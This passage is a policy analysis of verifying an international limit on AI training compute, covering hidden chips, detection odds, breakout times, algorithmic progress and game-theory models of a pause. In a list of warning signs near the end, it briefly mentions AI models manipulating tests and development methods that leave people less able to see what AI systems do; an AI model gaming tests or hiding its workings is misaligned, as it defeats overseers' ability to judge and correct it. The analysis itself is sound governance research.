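Purchase records are most useful for estimating how many chips a country could be hiding, which inspectors can do by subtracting the chips it declared from those it bought. At the moment this estimate would have a wide margin of error, because hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no publicly known owner. Records seldom give a location, although building permits and orders for cooling equipment may suggest one. Small sites also leave fewer records because they have fewer employees and suppliers.

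Intelligence agencies can follow up such leads without the other state's consent, by recruiting sources and intercepting communications. But Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find it hard to check what an intelligence agency reports. An agency may refuse to reveal how it learned of a site, and the accused state can say that the evidence is false. Intercepted internet traffic is unlikely to resolve such a dispute, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre.

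*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important. AI should make technical intelligence cheap, but it will also produce a great deal of disinformation. But security services may also use AI to predict where foreign spies will meet their sources, which would make the sources harder to run.

Whistleblowers need no new technology, and one well-placed person can reveal both where a site is and what it is for. The chance that someone reports a site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 20 people would then have an 18 per cent chance of exposure (1 − 0.99^20), and one with 100 people a 63 per cent chance. But nobody knows the true rate, and it could be far below 1 per cent in a state that punishes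 informants severely. A secret project may also need fewer people as AI takes over more technical work.

### What the methods add up to

Suppose that satellites have a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular site in a year, power records 40 per cent and human sources 30 per cent. These figures are invented. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79 per cent. Over two years, this chance rises to 96 per cent.

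In practice the methods would probably tend to fail together, because a government that takes great care over one kind of evidence is likely to take care over the others. Suppose that half of hidden sites belong to careless governments and half to careful ones:

| | Satellites | Power records | Human sources | At least one method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless government | 80% | 64% | 48% | 96% |
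| Careful government | 20% | 16% | 12% | 41% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 30% | 69% |

Each method is as good on average as before, but the combined chance of finding a site has dropped from 79 to 69 per cent. Waiting also helps less, because most of the sites still hidden belong to careful governments. After two years the chance is 82 per cent. In the worst case, the weaker methods would find only sites that the satellites had already found, and the combined chance would stay at 50 per cent.

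How high the chance needs to be depends on what the violator stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the mathematics of inspection, in which a rational violator cheats only if:

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

A 79 per cent chance of detection therefore deters a government unless it values success at more than about 3.8 times the penalty. That threshold falls to about 2.2 times at a 69 per cent chance and to 1 times at 50 per cent. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might value success so far above any penalty that even very good detection would not deter it.

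### False alarms

A search also produces false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. A method that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them would produce 100 to 300 false alarms. If there were only one hidden site, fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be correct. The INF missile treaty allowed at most 20 short-notice visits a year, and at that rate inspectors would need 5 to 15 years to check every flagged site.

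A second method that also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary sites, for unrelated reasons, would leave only one to three false alarms. Combining methods is therefore at least as valuable for ruling out ordinary sites as for finding undeclared data centres. However, an inspector who acts only when both methods flag a site will miss more real ones. If each method catches 80 per cent of undeclared data centres and their misses are unrelated, both will flag only 64 per cent.

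The total of 100 to 300 is also a minimum, because it counts only known data centres. A hidden one would presumably not be among them, so the search would have to include other buildings with similar power use. Parshall's figures give a rough idea of how many. About 492,000 American commercial buildings draw more than 50 kW on average. If nearly constant demand is as common among them as in the sample of 796, a power search would flag about 3,700. In a model designed to represent the whole country, only seven or eight have such constant demand. The sample wasn't chosen to be representative, so the true number could be much lower than 3,700, but a treaty body would want to find out before deciding how many inspectors to hire.

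### Two programmes that stayed hidden for years

The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on the banned weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973 that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed about 30,000 people at its height.

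In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American agencies suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited some of its sites in 1991. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

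Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers. Even if it employed an average of only 10,000 people, its staff had worked a combined total of about 150,000 years before a senior insider exposed it. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year, the first report would be expected after about 100 person-years of work, less than a thousandth of that total.

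Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors. It belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, and did some of the research at Tuwaitha in buildings the inspectors had no authority to search. One of its enrichment methods used giant electromagnets, a method the United States had given up after the Second World War, and American analysts did not realise what the main plant was for. Their target list at the start of the 1991 Gulf War included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

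Inspectors found Iraq's undeclared uranium enrichment programme because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi defector described the enrichment work, satellite images helped to show where the equipment had gone, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying it away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme the following month. It still held back important facts until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

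Both cases suggest that insiders are the best source on a hidden programme but may take a decade or more to appear. AI inspectors would have some advantages, because almost all advanced chips come from a few factories and satellite images are far better and more common than in the 1980s. But Biopreparat stayed hidden for about 16 years and Iraq's enrichment programme for about 10. A prohibited training run could finish within months, so a defector who took that long to come forward would be much too late.

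### MIRI's answer to the charge that states would cheat

The most common objection to MIRI's draft agreement is that a country such as China would sign it and start a secret project. A member of MIRI's team has replied that inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. The same person guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, but stresses that nobody knows. The number should fall as those chips wear out and the search continues. Restrictions on research would also make the hidden chips less useful.

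The rest of the reply is that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would take extreme measures to prevent it. If the first inspections left them in doubt, they would spend billions on better ones and demand more access. They would also threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any state that could not show it was complying, and that threat would deter most cheating.

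MIRI is probably right about new chips. Its guess about existing chips is harder to reconcile with its own limit, because even 10,000 H100s could complete a training run at that limit in about three days. Hiding that many chips would matter much less under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which they would take about eight years to reach.

The argument from political will is strongest for the governments that need the least checking, because a leader who fears superintelligence enough to accept intrusive inspections has little reason to build it in secret. Verification matters most for leaders who think the danger is exaggerated or who expect to control a superintelligence, and they would also be slower to accept those inspections.

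Demanding more access can also create problems. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves doubts. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use those doubts to demand still more assurance. In Iraq, this ended in war. The country faced some of the most intrusive inspections in history, backed by the threat of force, and still concealed important facts for four years. Threats can gain inspectors access but cannot prove that nothing is hidden, and in 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

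For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort with a year's preparation could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range comes from a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the diversion later. The group calls its uncertainty substantial and says its members' intuitions differed.

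The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 million is three times the top of MIRI's range, but the two are close as shares of the world's stock of chips. MIRI's range is 0.05 to 2.5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents in existence at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's estimate is for a later deal, and its figures imply a world stock of more than 100 million, which makes its share less than 1.5 per cent. If cheats can hide roughly the same share whenever an agreement begins, each year of delay adds to the number of chips that inspectors would have to find.

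## How quickly a secret project could pass the limit

The danger from hidden chips depends on how long a violator needs to use them. If a prohibited training run takes five years, inspectors who find the site after two can still stop it, but inspectors will almost certainly be too late to stop a run that takes a week. Nuclear analysts, who face the same problem, call the time a violator needs "breakout time".

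### Breakout time in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn its material into the metal parts of a weapon: 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 months from spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

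These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the process on dummy parts and finished the rest of the weapon. On those assumptions, detection should take about as long as the conversion, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA's goals for detecting a diversion are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is looser than this standard requires, because a state that began with metal could finish the conversion in ten days.

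The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a target for breakout time, which in that debate usually meant the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*). JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank, lists four factors that determine it: the size of the uranium stockpile, how enriched the uranium is, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges. The deal limited all four. Iran could keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and enrich more with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type (Arms Control Association, *Appendix D*). US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz wrote that this would extend breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years (reported by JTA).

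The year of warning would not have lasted even if Iran had complied fully. The Washington Institute pointed out that the deal let Iran install better centrifuges from the tenth year and enrich uranium without limit after the fifteenth, which would have cut breakout time almost to zero by 2030.

An AI limit has the same weakness as a limit on uranium enrichment. Trained weights are like enriched uranium, because much of the work has already gone into them, while chips are like centrifuges and better training methods are like more efficient centrifuges. The Iran deal set dates for when Iran could use more efficient centrifuges, but nobody can schedule discoveries in AI.

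### The test for a limit

A limit leaves enough warning if:

breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

If inspectors need six months to notice a violation and the parties need three more to confirm and stop it, breakout has to take more than nine months. JINSA judged that a breakout time of less than two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect an Iranian attempt and respond effectively. Inspectors already knew where Iran's main enrichment plants were, and a hidden data centre would be harder to detect, so two months is probably too short for an AI limit. The Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of one year, which is a more sensible benchmark.

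The result also depends on when the violation starts. Under MIRI's draft, a state breaks the agreement as soon as it fails to declare its chips, which gives inspectors time to catch it before training begins. If a treaty banned only large training runs, a state could legally prepare for one in secret.

Preparation can take months if the violator has no suitable building. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site is due to take 12. Finke therefore recommends that states give four months' notice before they withdraw from an agreement. With that notice period, the parties could leave and resume their own work before a country outside the agreement finished building a data centre.

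### How long the training run would take

The basic calculation is:

training time = compute needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.9 days. The table repeats the calculation for sites of other sizes and gives Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions about finding them.

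| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Can inspectors find the site? | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues' and Aguirre's bans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No distinctive sign | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | No distinctive sign | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Hard | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
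| 10,000 | Mostly, unless someone hides it | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, even if someone tries to hide it | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips, rather than the five years estimated here, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilisation.

The calculation also gives the number of chips that would reach each limit in one year, a rough counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity. It is about 80 chips for MIRI's ban, 800 for a ban at 10^25 FLOP and 80,000 for one at 10^27. Eighty chips fit in ten standard servers, which inspectors have little chance of finding from outside. Of the proposed bans, only those at 10^27 leave a year's warning against a hidden site of 10,000 chips, and a site of 100,000 would reach even that limit in less than a year.

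The previous section used an invented 79 per cent chance of finding a hidden site within a year. At that rate, inspectors would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a site with 10,000 chips before it completed a run of 10^24 FLOP. The chance would rise to 12 per cent for 10^25, 71 per cent for 10^26 and nearly 100 per cent for 10^27.

A secret project with a larger hidden stock of chips could pass the high limits too. The 500,000 H100-equivalents at the top of the MIRI team member's range could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months, and the AI Futures Project's 1.5 million could do it in 19 days.

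MIRI's ban is not necessarily the worst of the proposals, because the table only measures how soon a violator could break the rule. MIRI's ceiling is below the scale of some public models, so a state that passed it in three days would not yet have anything new or dangerous. Because the low ceiling leaves a margin between the rule and the danger, negotiators should measure breakout time up to the point where a violator has a dangerous system. Suppose that superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods (an invented figure). Ten thousand hidden chips would then need 79 years to build it from scratch, whichever ban was in force. The ban with the low ceiling would still be safer, because the violator could not begin with a lawful model trained at almost 10^27 FLOP.

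### What the calculation leaves out

A project takes longer than its final training run, because researchers test ideas on smaller models first and some full-sized runs fail. If the final run used a fifth of a project's total compute, a 29-day run would imply a project of almost five months. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements that look good at small scale fail at large scale, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* recounts. A project that copied a known recipe would need fewer experiments, but it could still fail on unfamiliar hardware, as DeepSeek did with Huawei's chips.

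The project would also need training data and skilled staff. It could collect much of the data in advance, and AI may replace some of the staff. Post-training needs additional compute, which published totals do not always include.

All of this makes a real breakout take longer, but a patient government could do much of it before breaking any rule. Treaty parties would be wise to assume, as the IAEA does, that a violator has already finished its preparations. Anthropic now uses the division of its computing power as one of three public measures of the pace of AI development. Similar figures from other developers would help negotiators judge how much time experiments add.

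Anthropic's disclosure that most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP makes the calculation more worrying. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes post-training. With Anthropic's methods, 100,000 hidden chips could therefore train such a model in under a month, and 10,000 could do it in under ten months. The post calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute.

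Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models may not include the strongest. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's most capable public line, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods have since become about three times as efficient. But by his own figures, a developer using the new methods could now match that model with about 10^26 FLOP, so his correction adds little to the time a secret project would need to pass the limit.

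Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, thinks a regulatory threshold at that level could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) also reports.

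### How fast better methods use up the margin

Better methods also shrink the gap between the compute a violator can gather and the compute a dangerous system needs. A tenfold gap would close in 2.1 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and in about one year if it fell ninefold.

The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining. Most newer estimates are higher:

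- Parker Whitfill and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), measured progress by the length of task that models can complete. They found a fall of about 3.5 times a year, including gains from post-training.
- Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They found about sixfold a year for the most capable models and ninefold for those that used compute most efficiently.
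- Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), looked at the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability. He found a fall of 16 to 60 times a year and expects about 20.
- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held the data and the size of the model fixed and found only 1.6 times a year.

Ho's own best guess, in the Epoch AI article, is tenfold.

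| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | | 1.8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 9 times | 3–40 | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 1 year |
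| MIRI, Scher's expectation | 20 times | 2–200 | 9 months |

The ranges are so wide partly because developers rarely publish their training compute. Researchers therefore estimate trends from a handful of models, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho also warns that developers may tune models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

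The higher estimates describe catching up with existing models, which is easier than surpassing them. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and took 3 per cent of the compute. But Ho notes that distillation does not produce capabilities beyond those of the larger model. Scher's figure is therefore more relevant to a secret project trying to match the best existing models, while the lower estimates are more relevant to one trying to surpass them.

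### Whether progress depends on large experiments

A small hidden cluster would be less dangerous if new methods only worked well in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides some evidence that this is the case, from training older and newer kinds of model at several scales. It found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend implies a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

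On this view, much of the apparently steady flow of discoveries came from companies using a few good ideas in ever larger runs. If a treaty froze the size of runs, measured progress would slow too, perhaps towards Gundlach's 1.6 times a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise attributes 80 to 90 per cent of frontier models' performance to the scale of their compute. But it also finds that better methods greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level, and a secret project could use those methods.

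Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^18 FLOP in their experiments, so their result for 10^23 FLOP is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. McCandlish's account of Anthropic's recent progress also suggests that progress can continue without larger training runs.

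Tom Davidson agrees in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that methods which need scale would slow AI's improvement of its own software, but he thinks the effect is probably small. AI companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow enough in that time to inflate the results much.

Negotiators can't yet assume that halting large training runs would stop the development of better training methods. A cautious government could plan for the computing power needed to reach the limit to fall threefold each year, and check whether the agreement would still work if it fell tenfold.

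### Head starts

A violator that starts from existing weights only has to do post-training, and 10,000 chips would pass MIRI's post-training ceiling in seven hours. Better post-training can also improve an old model a lot. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute. If a stolen model trained with 10^26 FLOP gained as much, it would do as well on those tests as one trained with 10^27. Ivanov found that open models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best ones, which also suggests that the owner of an old base model could keep making progress for some time.

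Spies could steal methods as well as weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. If the limit allowed licensed research, a secret project could therefore draw on the work of developers with far more chips.

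The longer an agreement is delayed, the faster a state could break out using chips it bought beforehand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's total stock of chips grows at the same rate, a state can hide a fixed share of it, and methods improve threefold a year, then each year of delay makes breakout 7.5 times faster. A state that would need 289 days to build a model under an agreement made today would need 39 days to build the same model under one made a year later.

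A project could also begin just below the limit. Suppose a licensed company trains a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP under a ban at 10^27, and its government secretly continues the run on 100,000 hidden chips. The run needs only another 10^26 FLOP, so it reaches the limit in 29 days instead of the 289 it would take from scratch. The Iran deal capped low-enriched uranium for a similar reason, since a large stock would have left Iran with less work to do. A treaty could require developers to keep their largest models well below the ban, or to store the weights where no single government could take them.

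The fastest breakout would be an open one, in which a government expels the inspectors and uses its declared chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days. Huawei's site at Horinger would need about a year for the same run. Inspectors would notice either breakout immediately, so the other country would have nearly all of that time to respond. China would therefore have less than a month if the United States broke out, while the United States would have about a year if China broke out at Horinger. Concentrating chips in a few large sites makes them easier to monitor, but it also makes an open breakout faster.

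### Would a secret project fall behind?

MIRI's team expects a secret project to fall behind, because its hidden chips would wear out and the restrictions on research would leave it short of new ideas. A commenter suggested that a drug cartel could buy unwanted chips, hire researchers who had lost their jobs to the ban, and gain a decisive advantage while no one else was advancing. A member of the team replied that chips would keep their value because people could still run existing models on them, and that few people know how to build frontier AI. This reply answers the cartel example well, but it is much less convincing for a state that already employs such people.

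The table below gives a rough idea of how long these obstacles might delay a secret project. It uses the invented figure of 10^28 FLOP for the compute needed to train a superintelligence with today's methods. It assumes that the project waits until better methods reduce the compute needed to what its chips can perform in a year, and then trains for that year.

| Hidden chips | Methods improve 1.6 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
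|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.3 years | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 100,000 | 5.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |

At the slowest rate, MIRI is probably right about the smaller project, because AI chips last only about three to six years. At the fastest rate, having a tenth as many chips delays the project by only a year, so the pace of research matters at least as much as the number of hidden chips. This helps explain why MIRI insists on restricting research despite the objections. Its own researcher's estimate of a twentyfold yearly fall would strengthen the case for the ban.

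Whether the project falls behind also depends on how fast everyone else is advancing. Under MIRI's halt, nobody else may advance, so even a slow secret project would eventually take the lead. Under Plan A, the monitored developers keep improving with almost all the world's chips, so a secret project would have to improve faster than they do. But Plan A also has their methods published, where a secret project could use them. A commenter on backslashN's post concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, and that the slowdown could not last as long.

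People who fear a small lead expect AI to speed up its own development. In a common model, each doubling of cumulative research makes software 2^*r* times as efficient, where *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* is above 1, AI that has taken over its own research improves faster and faster. A project a few months ahead could then gain years of progress before anyone caught up. The violator would also need to make less progress itself, because it would only have to build an AI able to do the research, and that AI could do the rest.

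Current estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ho doubts that there will be a runaway acceleration because he expects a shortage of compute to hold it back, but he still gives about a 15 per cent chance that software will become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. Davidson's argument suggests that part of this obstacle is weak. Small leads have not been decisive so far. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones, and China is still competing. This is only modestly reassuring, because until recently people did almost all of the research on both sides.

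The parties would also find it hard to know how far a secret project might have got after several years. MIRI's team has considered a supervised "shadow" project, which would use only as many chips as inspectors thought a violator had hidden and could show when the margin was running out. The team member who described the idea is undecided about it, because the project would develop the capabilities that the agreement is meant to prevent.

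## Getting states to join, and responding to violations

A warning from inspectors helps only if a government acts on it, and it deters a violator only if the violator expects a government to act. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a game between two rival powers that have agreed to pause AI development, in which each can keep to the pause or secretly advance. The first number in each cell is country A's score and the second is country B's.

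| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Gan chose the inputs for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and sole control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing takes 0.8 off a country's score, and pausing takes off 0.2. Two countries that pause share control equally, so each scores 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone scores 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

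### When restraint is stable

Without inspections, each country scores higher by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and score 1, although both would score 2.5 if neither advanced. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of exposing a secret advance before it succeeds, and the other country then restarts its own programme. A country caught cheating scores 1 instead of 3.2, so cheating scores 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. That is less than 2.5 once *q* passes 32 per cent.

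Inspections can therefore make restraint stable even when they are far from certain to catch cheating. But at a 32 per cent chance of exposure, a government that cheats anyway goes undetected 68 per cent of the time. Racing also remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too.

The result depends heavily on how much a government values sole control. If Gan's other numbers stay the same, a government that values it at less than 2 does better by pausing, whether or not its rival does. As the value rises, deterring cheating requires a higher chance of exposure, but never more than 70 per cent, because exposure brings the rival back into the race, which removes much of the gain from cheating.

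Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), adds that states can verifiably constrain frontier development. In Gan's model, mutual restraint is rational without inspectors only for governments that care fairly little about sole control. For other governments, it depends on whether the constraints can be verified.

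Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), compare the contest to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who is sure of the other's help has no reason to leave, so evidence of compliance is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation in Gan's game also requires a credible response to cheating.

### The argument that racing stays rational

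The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a nearly permanent advantage. Washington and Beijing may both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Because only the winner benefits while everyone shares the risk of extinction, "the rational move is to ignore the risk". On this view, deterrence makes things worse, because each side has a reason to launch an unfinished system before its rival does.

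*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formula:

security = own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability

Here *ψ* is a positive number that measures rivalry. If safety work slows development, a country that does more of it falls behind, so both countries cut it to the minimum. This result is unsurprising because the formula has no term for a catastrophe that destroys both countries. The formula describes governments that think only about relative strength.

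The Lowy argument accounts for the catastrophe, and it is a strong objection to pausing alone or relying on a promise. It is weaker against a verified pause, because a country that cannot expect to win in secret has less reason to try. The article concludes that stopping the race requires changing countries' incentives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that verification could do this by making a large lead harder to build, which lowers the expected value of defecting.

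A government that doubts the danger is harder to persuade to join. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes in its discussion that if the risk of catastrophe is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, both sides prefer racing to pausing. Gan similarly finds that when an unrestricted race by one country carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, an agreement is worth its monitoring costs for only the first few days. Better inspections would reduce those costs, but governments would also need evidence that the danger is real.

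### How long deterrence lasts

Monitoring costs money, and a country will pay only so much before the agreement stops being worth joining. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If inspectors expose cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is:

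1 − e^(−*mw*)

The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 per cent. At Gan's assumed price, both countries would refuse to pay for enough monitoring if they had less than 6.9 months.

The time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. A programme that began one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would take 5.7 months. In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

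| Change to the example | Last month in which both would still agree |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

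Plan A's scenario includes a five-year pause, longer than any case in the table. The dates depend on Gan's chosen inputs and aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. They also rest on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, although in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. But the basic mechanism is plausible, and it strengthens the case for limiting chip production as well as AI development.

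Gan's last case also suggests that close rivals would have less time to enforce an agreement. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This complicates an argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because cooperation can preserve the balance of power.

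### Proposals for reaching a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

Gan's model supports the point about second place. The agreement lasts about 19 months if the leader would hold half of control, about 11 months at 55 per cent, and about three months at 60 per cent. A follower with a smaller share gains less from keeping the peace, so it is more tempted to cheat.

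A threat to slow China's AI development would give it a reason to join a deal by making refusal worse for it. The obvious target is China's access to foreign chips and cloud computing, which it still needs. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives the leader another month and a half before the follower catches up. But the threat weakens as China makes more of its own chips, and carrying it out would push China to do so faster. Washington would also have to make a credible promise to relax its controls if China agreed, because otherwise China would gain nothing by agreeing.

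Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would avoid bargaining over rank or a permanent speed limit. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appeared. Shlomit Wagman's suggested signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests
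- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- development methods that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing

Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and unattractive enough that complying is the better choice. Gan's 32 per cent threshold follows the same logic. The plan is less demanding for governments than a ceiling, because they would not have to give up anything until a sign appeared. However, most of the signs are visible only from inside a company. Computing power is the exception, since outsiders can estimate some increases from buildings and purchases. Governments could also disagree about whether a sign had appeared, just when they most needed to slow AI development.

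Wagman's plan requires each government to have confidence in the evidence, but not to trust the other's intentions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, likewise says that a pacing deal requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

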